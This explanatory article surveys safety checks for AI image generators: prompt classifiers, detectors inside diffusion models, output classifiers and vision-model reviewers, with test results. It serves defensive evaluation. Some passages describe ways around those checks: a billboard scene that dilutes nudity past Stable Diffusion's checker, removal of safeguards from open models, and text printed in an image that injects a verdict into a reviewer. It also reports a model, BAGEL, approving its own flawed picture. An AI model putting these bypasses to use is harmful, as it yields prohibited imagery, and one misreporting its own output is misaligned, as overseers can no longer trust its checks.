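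These numbers don't show how many unsafe pictures the detectors would let through, because the researchers counted a prompt as unsafe whether or not it led to an unsafe picture. One of their collections, I2P, contains prompts that real users wrote. *InGuard* tested I2P prompts for pornographic content on five newer image models, and only 3% to 16% of the pictures were pornographic. If a detector misses such a prompt, the user will usually get an acceptable picture anyway. The three detectors are also public tools from 2022 to 2024, and a provider may have better ones.

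The InGuard researchers got far better results with a prompt classifier trained for the purpose. Its recall ranged from 93.4% to 97.6%, depending on the image model. The classifier reads the same text whichever model is used, so recall here seems to mean the share of requests it flagged among those that led to a violating picture.

There are two reasons not to expect this in practice. First, the researchers made the training and test prompts by the same method, and they leave adversarial rewriting to future work. Second, the classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have led to an acceptable picture. Many of those requests were risky anyway, and a provider may not mind blocking them, but the classifier also flagged 8% of the harmless prompts.

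### Detectors inside the image model

A detector inside the image model can use information that doesn't exist yet when a prompt classifier runs. The detectors in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* and *InGuard* do this in different ways.

CSTI takes advantage of a common technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step, the image model processes the half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. It then uses the difference to steer the picture toward the prompt. CSTI looks at a similar difference in one of the model's inner layers:

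D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt),

where H stands for the layer's numbers, which cover every part of the picture. This shows how the prompt is affecting the picture at that moment. Since the image model computes both versions anyway, getting D costs little.

D contains too many numbers for a simple classifier, so CSTI summarizes them. For each of the layer's many channels, which respond to different features, it calculates the mean of D over the whole picture and the root mean square, which is the square root of the mean of D². If D is +3 in one half of the picture and −3 in the other, the mean is 0, as if the prompt had no effect, but the root mean square is 3. CSTI caught an average of 94.5% of unsafe prompts with both values, 85.9% with the mean alone, and 82.6% with the root mean square alone.

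The detector collects these values at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a simple classifier decides whether to stop generating the image. The researchers trained the classifier on 144 examples of the forbidden content and 256 harmless ones, without any adversarial prompts. It still recognized most of the adversarial prompts in the test, presumably because a disguised prompt has to push the picture toward the forbidden content to work.

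InGuard's detector tries to predict the finished picture. The image models in that study learn to move in a straight line from random noise, x₀, to the finished picture, x₁. (Both are in the compressed form that the model works with.) At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the half-finished picture is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

The model's job is to predict the direction of the line, v = x₁ − x₀. Combining the two formulas gives

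x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t)v,

so the software can jump ahead to an estimate of the finished picture. Take a single number in the picture that starts at 2 and should end up at 10. The direction is 8. At t = 0.4, the number has reached 5.2, and the estimate is 5.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 10. In reality, the model's prediction of v isn't perfect, so the estimate is only approximate, but a classifier can already recognize much of the scene in it.

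With the image model Z-Image-Turbo, the detector classified each picture after four of nine steps. It caught 95.6% of the violating pictures and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the acceptable ones. A similar classifier that checked the finished picture caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 8.8%, so checking early was almost as accurate in this case.

Both detectors save time, but only on the requests that they stop:

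- **CSTI** reduced the time for a stopped request by 61% to 72%. With Z-Image, the slowest of the five models, this meant 23 seconds instead of 62.
- **InGuard** avoided 50% to 56% of the steps. Its researchers didn't measure how much time this saved.

Deciding even earlier saves more but makes the detector less reliable. At step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88% of the nudity prompts and 85% of the violence prompts.

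CSTI also beat the earlier detector from *Seeing It Before It Happens*, which uses the noise prediction at step 5. At the same false-positive rate of 5%, that detector caught 91% of unsafe prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 76% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers who developed CSTI ran the comparison themselves, so its lead might be smaller in an independent test. But the drop suggests a detector that works well with one image model may work much worse with another.

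These detectors cover only the content their developers trained them to recognize. CSTI needs a separate detector for each combination of image model and type of content, and the researchers built them for nudity and violence. InGuard's detector covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. Neither system would flag an unrequested picture of a politician. A detector that decides at step 15 also can't check what the other 35 steps add.

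As with the earlier detectors, only someone who runs the image model can install CSTI and InGuard. CSTI needs the numbers from an inner layer. InGuard needs the half-finished picture and the predicted direction, which it gets through extra code attached to the drawing process. Both must be able to stop the image model before it finishes. A developer using an open model can do all this, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads the model can remove such safeguards. Developers who buy pictures from another company have to check the finished pictures instead.

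## Training a classifier to recognise unsafe generated images

An output classifier can be small, and its quality depends heavily on its training pictures and labels. For example, the first version of OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3 missed 63 of 64 especially hard pictures. The last version missed 14, mostly because OpenAI had corrected the labels and added new training pictures.

### From a picture to a score

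A typical classifier works in four steps:

1. Software crops or shrinks the picture to the size that the encoder accepts, such as 224 by 224 pixels.
2. The image encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the picture's embedding.
3. A scoring model turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Software compares the score with the threshold and blocks or delivers the picture.

Many classifiers use the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so the scoring model doesn't have to learn from scratch what a person or a knife looks like. It can be as simple as a weighted sum:

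z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The second formula converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, with weights of 1, 3 and −2 and b = −2. Then z = 0.2 + 2.7 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.7, and the score is 0.85. The classifier would block this picture at a threshold of 0.8 but let it through at 0.9.

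The developers train the classifier on pictures labelled 1 for violating or 0 for acceptable. With the usual method, each picture changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. If the picture above is violating and correctly labelled 1, the gap is 0.15 and the weights hardly change. If it is wrongly labelled 0, the gap is 0.85, so it changes the weights more than five times as much.

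Developers can train the encoder along with the scoring model, or freeze it and train only the scoring model. Training takes little compute when the encoder is frozen, but the scoring model then can't use any detail that the encoder leaves out.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The developers of Stable Diffusion built a safety checker without using labeled pictures. CLIP has a second encoder for text, and it is trained to make a picture's embedding resemble that of a fitting caption, so software can compare a picture directly with a forbidden word. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the checker makes this comparison, because it came without documentation.

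The checker turns the picture into 768 numbers and measures how closely they match each stored concept:

similarity = (x · c) / (|x| |c|),

where x is the embedding of the picture and c is the embedding of the concept. There are 17 concepts, each with its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture exceeds any of these thresholds, the software blacks it out.

Three more concepts describe children. If a picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17 concepts by 0.01. For example, the threshold for "nude" is 0.19, so a picture with a similarity of 0.185 would normally get through, but the checker blocks it if it also resembles "young child".

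The software stored the concepts only as numbers, so developers who used it couldn't read what it blocked. The researchers ran a long list of words through the same text encoder and looked for matches, which gave them 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All 17 are about nudity or sex, so the checker gave developers no protection against violence or gore.

Two other weaknesses come from the encoder, so they can also affect classifiers that use CLIP in a different way:

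- **Dilution.** The embedding describes the whole picture. The researchers got explicit pictures past the checker by asking for a billboard above a street that showed a naked man. Most of such a picture is street, which moves its embedding away from "nude".
- **Odd associations.** The checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". For some reason, CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work).

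The checker is old, but researchers still use it. In 2026, Friedrich and colleagues used it as one of four classifiers to evaluate their generated pictures.

### How OpenAI corrected the labels for DALL·E 3

OpenAI built its classifier to find nudity or sexual content, which it calls "racy" content. The classifier consists of a frozen CLIP image encoder and a small scoring model. Unlike Stable Diffusion's checker, the scoring model learned from labeled pictures, and getting the labels right was one of the main problems.

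At first, OpenAI used a text classifier to sort the prompts into safe and unsafe, and gave each picture the label of its prompt, so nobody had to look at the pictures. But when an unsafe prompt produced an acceptable picture, the wrong label taught the scoring model to treat harmless content, for example two fully dressed people on a sofa, as a violation. The first version blocked 22.3% of the acceptable pictures in one test set.

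Checking every training picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used an image classifier from Microsoft to correct the labels:

1. Microsoft's classifier gave every picture a score for how likely it was to be racy. It also gave a yes-or-no answer, but OpenAI found this unreliable for its purposes.
2. OpenAI ranked the pictures in each group, racy and non-racy, by their scores.
3. People checked a sample of 1,024 pictures by hand.
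4. From these checks, OpenAI chose the score at which a picture should count as racy, and used it to relabel the whole collection.

The people's judgments served only to choose a cutoff, so 1,024 of them could be enough to relabel a much larger collection. But if Microsoft's classifier gives a low score to a certain kind of racy picture, such as a watercolor nude, the new classifier will learn from the relabeled collection to miss it too.

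### How OpenAI made the classifier notice small regions

In some pictures, only a small area was offensive, as with the billboard in the street. OpenAI made training pictures of this kind by cutting and pasting. It started with 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy pictures, choosing ones that an earlier version of the classifier had classified with confidence, so that few would be mislabelled.

The software then picked a random region covering 20% of each non-racy picture, filled it with a racy picture, and labelled the result racy. From these examples alone, the classifier could have learned that any picture with a pasted rectangle is racy. To prevent this, OpenAI made a second copy of each non-racy picture and filled the same region with another non-racy picture. The two copies differ only in what the rectangle shows, so the classifier has to use the rectangle's content to tell them apart.

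The last change affected only how the classifier inspected new pictures. It had been scoring only a square from the center of each picture. If a picture is 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, this square covers 56% of it and leaves out 350 pixels on each side. OpenAI therefore had the classifier score three squares, at the left, center and right (or top, center and bottom), and used the highest score.

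### What each step achieved

OpenAI tested the classifier on several sets of pictures. The "alpha" set presumably comes from the early trial of DALL·E 3, which OpenAI also calls the alpha trial. "Hard64" consists of 64 violating pictures, many of them with a small offensive region. For a third set, "eval1", OpenAI was mainly interested in false positives. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

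| Version of the classifier | Miss rate on alpha | Miss rate on hard64 | False-positive rate on eval1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 26.5% | 98.4% (63 pictures) | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 17.0% | 89.1% (57) | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 10.2% | 62.5% (40) | 9.6% |
| More pictures with corrected labels | 7.5% | 51.6% (33) | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 7.5% | 35.9% (23) | 10.4% |
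| Three squares instead of one | 6.1% | 21.9% (14) | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels improved every measure and reduced false positives more than any other step, which makes sense if the old labels had taught the classifier to block acceptable pictures. Training on the cut-and-paste pictures did not change the miss rate on the alpha set, but it helped the classifier catch ten more of the hard pictures. If OpenAI had tested only on the alpha set, this step might have seemed useless.

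How much a step helps can depend on the steps before it. OpenAI found that adding the three squares to the first version of the classifier caught only one more hard picture, while adding them to the last version caught nine more. Checking the right part of a picture helps much more once the classifier is better at recognising unsafe content.

On eval1, the classifier improved only on false positives. It missed 11.1% of the violating pictures at the start and 11.9% at the end.

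### How far to trust these numbers

The hard set has only 64 pictures, so each one changes the miss rate by 1.6 percentage points. If they were a random sample of hard pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 13.5% to 33%. That is precise enough to show that the last version is far better than the first, but not to distinguish a classifier with a miss rate of 20% from one with 30%.

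The 64 pictures also weren't a random sample, so the 21.9% doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in everyday use. Because the set has no acceptable pictures, it can't measure false positives, and a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect result. If the developers check the same 64 pictures after every change and keep whatever improves the result, the final result will somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. A second hard set that nobody looks at until the end would avoid this.

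The alpha set may not be much bigger. OpenAI doesn't give its size, but the smallest number of violating pictures that fits all the published percentages is 147. If the set has 147, the improvement from 7.5% to 6.1% in the last row is a difference of two pictures.

It would also be a mistake to read the bottom row as one classifier's trade-off between a 6.1% miss rate and a 10.4% false-positive rate, because the two numbers come from different sets. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the alpha set, but another of its measures offers a clue. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random violating picture gets a higher score than a random acceptable one. After the cut-and-paste step it was 95.6% on eval1 but only 85.1% on alpha. For a classifier whose recall rises ever more slowly as the developer accepts more false positives, which is the normal pattern,

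false-positive rate ≥ 1 + recall − 2 × AUC.

With a recall of 92.5%, this gives 1 + 0.925 − 1.702, so the classifier probably blocked about 22% of the acceptable pictures in the alpha set.

The three squares also look better in the table than they may be in practice. Using the highest of three scores can only raise a picture's score, so it should produce some extra false positives, yet the rate on eval1 stays at exactly 10.4%. Perhaps those pictures are square, in which case all three crops are the same. If the crops were three unrelated pictures, the false-positive rate would rise to

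1 − (1 − 0.104)³ ≈ 28%.

Real crops overlap and show the same scene, so the increase would be smaller, but a developer who copies this method should still measure it on wide and tall pictures.

### Why the training pictures should be generated ones

Photos with reliable labels are easier to find than generated pictures with reliable labels, so developers may train a classifier on photos alone. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested how well such classifiers work on generated pictures. They collected photos from the web and pictures from an AI art gallery, labeled them by hand, and ran several classifiers on both groups.

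They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of blocked pictures that really are violating:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's checker had an F1 score of 0.833 for real photos and 0.727 for generated pictures. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on generated pictures, did better on generated pictures (0.815) than on real photos (0.692).

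This comparison is suggestive, but the two groups contained different scenes, so the generated pictures may have been harder for some classifiers. A smaller experiment by Qu and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only the presentation of unsafe photos that the classifiers had recognised. They used Stable Diffusion to turn the photos into oil paintings, at six strengths, and made other versions that divided each photo into a grid. They then discarded the versions whose content had changed, which left 17 photos and 153 variations.

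Three classifiers trained on photos generally did worse as the painting style got stronger and the grid got finer. The test used only seventeen photos, but the scenes stayed the same, so they are unlikely to explain the decline. If a product puts four pictures into one grid, the developer should run the classifier on each picture before combining them.

Generated pictures vary widely, and a provider may replace its image model several times a year. For *FlowGuard*, Yang and colleagues trained a single detector on pictures from several families of image models, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen-Image, PixArt and Flux, and also tested it on models not represented in the training data. They argue that building a new detector for every image model is expensive and leads to inconsistent rules. Their detector checks unfinished pictures, but the argument also applies to finished ones.

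### Two newer classifiers

*InGuard* (2026) trained classifiers for finished pictures, mainly as a comparison for its detector inside the image model. It avoided OpenAI's first mistake by having a model label each picture from its visible content alone. When a blurry or half-hidden subject leaves doubt, the labeling rules treat it as safe.

The classifier has one shared encoder and three outputs, for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. The researchers fine-tuned it on generated pictures, including a separate group of borderline ones, such as suggestive pictures without nudity. They put all pictures that came from the same source photo in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't do well on the test by recognising near-copies of its training pictures.

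*InGuard* reports that training on more pictures modestly reduced both misses and false positives. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 pictures lowered the miss rate from 6.9% to 4.1% for pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 and from 12.3% to 8.7% for pictures from FLUX.2-klein-base-9B. The false-positive rate fell from 9.6% to 6.9% for Qwen pictures and from 7.8% to 5.7% for FLUX pictures.

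The encoder's size mattered less. For pictures from Z-Image-Turbo, an encoder with about 28 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had an average F1 score of 92.8%, and one seven times as large had 93.3%. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on pictures and labels rather than on a larger encoder.

The same model labeled both the training and the test pictures, so all these figures measure agreement with that model. If it regularly misses something, the classifier can learn to miss it too and still score well.

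*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a larger classifier from Google, with 4 billion parameters. Google made about 10,000 training pictures for each of three policies: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. To vary the pictures, its software built prompts by combining entries from lists of topics, places, contexts and art styles. One prompt was for a pointillist painting of an attack on a market in Marrakech. Google also added 120,000 real pictures, chosen for their suspicious captions.

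The classifier is a model that reads images and text. It receives the picture with a written policy and the question whether the picture violates it, and has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Leaving out two adjustable constants, the score is

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. So the developer can still set a threshold, as with a simpler classifier.

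Google gave special attention to borderline cases. It looked for prompts that an earlier classifier, ShieldGemma 1, judged differently from a much larger model, and made training pictures from them. *ShieldGemma 2* reports precision and recall with and without these pictures. Together with the share of violating pictures in the test, this is enough to calculate the false-positive rates:

| Policy | Miss rate without borderline pictures | Miss rate with them | False-positive rate without them | False-positive rate with them |
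|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 8.6% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| Dangerous content | 9.1% | 8.1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Violence or gore | 10.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% | 10.4% |

Training on the borderline pictures mostly helped the classifier avoid blocking safe images. For dangerous content, it cut false positives by almost half, while the miss rates changed by less than two percentage points. With about 500 test pictures per policy, such small changes in the miss rates could be due to chance.

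Google made the test pictures with much the same software as the training pictures, which probably helped the classifier. Its F1 score for sexual content was 88.6% in Google's test but 64.2% on pictures from *UnsafeBench*.

### What fixed categories cannot express

Like the detectors inside the image model, an output classifier detects only what it was trained to recognize. The DALL·E 3 classifier for racy pictures doesn't flag a severed hand, and the *InGuard* classifier doesn't flag Pikachu, which isn't one of the five characters it covers. To add a sixth character, the developers would have to collect and label new pictures and retrain the classifier.

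Classifiers with different categories can therefore disagree widely about the same pictures. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, ran three of them on more than 138,000 generated pictures:

- **NudeNet**, which looks for exposed body parts, flagged 31%.
- **Stable Diffusion's checker** flagged 36%.
- **Q16**, which looks for morally objectionable content more broadly, flagged 12%.

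The name of a prompt category can be misleading. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 41% of the pictures generated from prompts about social bias, slightly more than the 40% for sexual prompts. The checker checks only for sexual concepts, so it can't have been detecting bias. Either many of those pictures contained nudity or the checker made many mistakes, and we can't tell which without human labels.

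Classifiers also have trouble with exceptions. A provider might want to allow nudity in a drawing for a medical textbook and forbid it elsewhere. A single nudity score can't separate the two at any threshold, because the medical drawing may show more nudity than a picture that breaks the rules. The developers could train a second classifier to recognise medical drawings and write a rule that combines the two scores, like the rule about children in Stable Diffusion's checker. But they would need a new rule, and often new training pictures, for every exception.

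The score measures how confident the classifier is that a picture belongs to the category, not how bad the picture is. A mild violation in plain view can get 0.95, while a much worse one in a dark corner gets 0.6. A company that makes an app for children may want to block suggestive pictures too, but lowering the threshold of a pornography classifier would mainly block more pictures that the classifier is unsure about. Training on labels that record severity would be better. The labels for *InGuard* include a level for borderline pictures, but the researchers count that level as acceptable when they train and test the classifier.

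Some violations depend on how the parts of a picture relate to each other. A photo of a family and the sentence "they don't belong here" are harmless separately, but not when the sentence is printed across the photo. *ShieldGemma 2* says that its classifier isn't designed for such combinations or for reading a whole conversation. *InGuard*'s labelling rules ignore text in the picture, so the labels don't teach its classifier what the text means.

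Developers can change which categories ShieldGemma 2 checks for by replacing its written policy, without retraining the classifier. But Google fine-tuned it for only three policies, so a developer who writes a fourth needs to test the classifier on new images before relying on it.

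## Having a vision-capable model review the image

When a vision-capable model reviews images, the provider can add an exception to its written policy in one sentence, such as allowing nudity in medical drawings. The exception only helps if the model's verdict depends on the policy, but in a 2026 test, most models rarely judged the same picture correctly under two different policies.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

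A review usually takes four steps:

1. Software puts the finished picture into the reviewer's context as an image, along with the policy.
2. It may add the image prompt, the user's conversation, or both.
3. The reviewer writes its verdict in a fixed format.
4. Software reads the verdict and delivers or blocks the picture.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reviewer whose policy lists, for each category, what a picture "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. To allow something, the developer moves its line from the first list to the second. This is useful for something like cannabis, which is legal in some countries but not others.

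LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category, and a rationale in ordinary language. The software needs only the rating to block a picture. The rationale can help an employee who handles complaints, but it is a little less reliable. People who checked the answers for Helff and colleagues agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the rationales.

Whether an image is acceptable can depend on the prompt and the conversation. For example, OpenAI's rules for the GPT-4o generator allow hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context. A picture of a Nazi flag might be meant for a history lesson or for a rally, and if the picture doesn't show which, the reviewer needs to see the request.

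Context can also lead the model to judge an image more strictly. OpenAI notes that users may bully someone with pictures that only the victim would understand. For example, a picture of a pig in a school uniform looks harmless unless the conversation mentions that "Piggy" is a classmate's nickname.

But the conversation also contains anything the user wrote to mislead the system. Anyone can claim to be a history teacher, and the reviewer can't verify it. A developer who shows the reviewer the conversation should therefore test the reviewer with false claims as well as true ones.

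### OpenAI's reviewer

In March 2025, OpenAI was already using a separate reasoning model to check finished pictures from its GPT-4o generator. This model, which OpenAI trained for the task, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Text and image classifiers checked the input.

In April 2026, OpenAI described a "safety reasoning model" for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that checks all text and images going into the image tool, then checks the final picture before the user sees it. If it finds a violation at either point, the process stops. In OpenAI's test, the safety model caught 87.3% of the violating pictures from the standard mode.

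The design for Images 2.5, from September 2026, is much the same, but OpenAI now describes analyzing uploaded pictures and prompts together to find malicious edits. A photo of a teacher holding a coffee is harmless on its own, and so is the instruction "replace the cup with a bottle of vodka", so a check that examines them separately could miss the harmful edit. OpenAI also now uses language models instead of classifiers to screen requests before an image is generated.

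OpenAI doesn't disclose how large the reviewer is, how long it takes, or whether it gets the whole conversation. The Images 2.5 reviewer considers the prompt's intent, so it presumably gets some version of the prompt. An auditor should ask which version, since the chat model's rewrite may have dropped wording that would have revealed the user's intent.

### Diagrams and text in pictures

OpenAI also asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the results were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological risk policy for images, and the safety reasoning model applies it to all inputs and outputs.

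An infographic about making a toxin can look much like one about baking sourdough. Both may show jars, arrows, temperatures and times, so a classifier that recognises objects and scenes has little information to tell them apart. The reviewing model has to read the labels and work out what the steps would produce.

The reviewing model also needs a sharp copy of the picture. Images 2.0 can make pictures at up to 2K resolution, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). If software shrinks a picture from 2,048 pixels wide to the 224 that many small classifiers accept, letters 30 pixels high end up about 3 pixels high, too small for a person or a model to read.

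OpenAI tested the reviewer on 772 images in this risk category. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its safeguards for biological risk in text, but gives no figures for either. If all 772 images violated the policy, the test could measure the reviewer's recall but not its precision. Measuring precision would also require harmless images, ideally ones such as biology textbook diagrams that are easy to mistake for dangerous images.

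For Images 2.5, OpenAI asked the image models questions about biology and cybersecurity and had them write their reasoning and final answer in an image. It graded only the final answer. Neither of the two new models reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological policy as a precaution. This test measures what the image models can write, so it isn't evidence of how well the reviewer can read that text.

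Reading text in an image seems to be harder for reviewing models than recognising a scene. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 existing models and found that many did better on nudity and violence than on text in images, private information, brands and regulated goods.

### Three open reviewers

Developers who don't want to train a reviewer can download one. These are the figures that the developers of three such models report from their own tests:

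| | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion (there is also a version with 0.5 billion) | 4 billion | 12 billion |
| Categories | 9, including hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty | 3: sexually explicit, dangerous, violence or gore | 14, including privacy, elections and weapons (one is for text only) |
| Output | Rating, category and rationale | "Yes" or "No", which software can turn into a score | "safe", or "unsafe" with codes such as S9 |
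| Test set | 824 samples, from an image database and web searches | About 500 generated pictures for each policy | Meta's own test set, here the part with one image per prompt |
| Recall | 91% | 90% to 92% | 41% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 8% to 10% | 9% |

Helff and colleagues don't give LlavaGuard's false-positive rate, but it follows from the balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of acceptable images that the reviewer lets through. With a balanced accuracy of 90.84% and a recall of 91.39%, that share is

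2 × 90.84% − 91.39% = 90.29%,

so LlavaGuard wrongly blocks 9.7%.

The table can't show which reviewer is best, because each column comes from a different test. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the document that accompanies Meta's model, reports a recall of 41%, which is how often the model caught a chat model's unsafe output. Meta built it to check conversations in which a chat model answers questions about images, and most of its categories define a violation by what the response does, such as encouraging violent crime. Its recall on generated pictures could be higher or lower than 41%.

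Helff and colleagues tested an earlier version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, and found that it caught only 0.56% of the unsafe images, which would be 2 out of 360. They attribute this to its focus on conversations.

Meta also warns that Llama Guard 4 may need up-to-date knowledge to judge some categories, such as defamation and elections. If a picture shows a poster with the wrong election date, a reviewer that doesn't know the right date can't recognise the violation. Meta adds that the model may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. A small nudity classifier can't follow instructions, but the words "This image complies with the policy" printed in a corner of a picture might influence a reviewer that reads text. Developers should therefore include such pictures in their tests.

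Newer open reviewers cover more kinds of content. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer for text, images, video and audio that reasons before it decides, using a reward that discourages unnecessary reasoning. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer that checks content against the current rules one by one. It also notes that tests of reviewers rarely include an image and a text that are each safe alone but harmful together.

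### Does the verdict follow the policy?

Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard to follow changes in its policy. They took images that violated the default rules, changed the rules to allow the violated category, and relabeled the images from unsafe to safe. Based on their published scores, the larger model got about 89% of such cases right in the test.

The correct answer in these cases is always "safe", so a model that approves everything would get them all right. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 100% by the same calculation, although it caught almost no unsafe images under the default rules. A proper test has to evaluate the same picture under both policies.

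Song and colleagues built such a test from 265 images and 2,000 pairs of an image and a set of rules. The rules come from settings such as social media, family protection, medical education and journalism. Each set has one rule for each of seven topics, and the correct verdict is to block the image if any rule forbids it. Almost every image is paired with some sets that allow it and others that forbid it.

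They then counted how often a model got both sides right. Suppose the picture is a medical drawing of a naked body. The model gets a point only if it allows the drawing under the rules for medical education and blocks it under the family rules. A model that gives the same verdict both times gets nothing. These are some of the results:

| Model | F1 score | Right under both policies | Time per decision |
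|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9% | 10.5% | 3.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48.1% | 18.6% | 0.12 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning | 52.4% | 29.8% | 13.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 70.6% | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

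The F1 scores are misleading here. About half of the combinations call for a block, so a model that blocked everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 50%, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 67%.

Only Gemini and the researchers' own model beat that. The third column is more informative. If only the verdict counts, tossing a coin each time would get both sides right 25% of the time, so most of the other models must often repeat their verdict when the rules change.

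The researchers' model, PolicyShiftGuard, learned from pairs of examples with the same picture and different rules. OpenAI's cut-and-paste pictures for DALL·E 3 used the same idea, except that there the rules stayed the same and a part of the picture changed. In addition to the usual training, each pair adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂)).

Here s₁ is the model's score for blocking under the rules that forbid the picture, s₂ is its score under the rules that allow it, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. Suppose m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7. The gap is 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the penalty disappears. Without this penalty, the larger model's average F1 score fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

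PolicyShiftGuard had an advantage in half of the test because it had trained on the same family of policies. On policies that were new to it, it gave the right verdict 69.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 90% for people. It still got both sides of a pair right more often than Gemini (70.4% against 55.9%). So a small specialised reviewer can learn to follow the rules it is given, but a large general model may apply unfamiliar rules more accurately.

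*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) also found that results depend heavily on the policy. LlavaGuard's larger model scored from 17 to 66 across five policies. A developer who changes a reviewer's policy should therefore retest the reviewer on borderline pictures, using both a policy that allows them and one that doesn't.

Whether a reviewer should reason at length is less clear. Versions of PolicyShiftGuard that wrote out their reasoning did worse than versions that answered immediately, by 12.3 points for the larger model, but reasoning helped Qwen get more pairs right. The benefit may depend on how a model is trained to reason, so the PolicyShiftGuard result isn't much evidence against OpenAI's reasoning monitor, whose training OpenAI describes only briefly.

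### When a model checks its own picture

All the reviewers so far are separate from the model that requested the picture. A chat model can also review the picture it requested, if the software puts the picture into its context. A unified model, which both reads and makes pictures, can generate the picture and review it itself.

Such a check seems attractive because the model already knows what the user wants, and if it finds a mistake it can order a correction. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, tested a system of this kind, though with a separate model as the critic:

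1. The image model draws a picture.
2. The critic compares it with the prompt and suggests a change.
3. The critic also decides whether to edit this picture, go back to the previous one, start again or stop.
4. The system repeats this until the critic stops it or the budget runs out.

The researchers compared this with drawing many separate pictures and picking the best, using the same number of calls to the image models. They also combined both methods by running two series of corrections side by side. With this combination, on prompts at the hardest of seven levels of complexity, the share of pictures that got everything right rose from 49.6% to 66.5% with Qwen-Image, from 51.3% to 61.9% with GPT-Image-1, and from 55.4% to 63.7% with Google's Nano Banana. People preferred the pictures from the new method 58.7% of the time.

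So inspecting a picture helps, even when the alternative gets the same number of attempts. But with up to 16 calls to the image models, a third of Qwen-Image's pictures still had at least one mistake. The critic was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a close relative of Nano Banana, which improved the least of the three image models. This is consistent with related models overlooking the same mistakes, but the image models also differ in many other ways.

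A model that checks its own pictures can approve obvious errors. *AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unified model BAGEL often did this, but gives no rate. In one of BAGEL's pictures, a hand with a pair of scissors cast a shadow that didn't fit the light. BAGEL approved the picture when asked whether it matched the request, but found the problem with the shadow when told that the picture contained mistakes and asked what they were.

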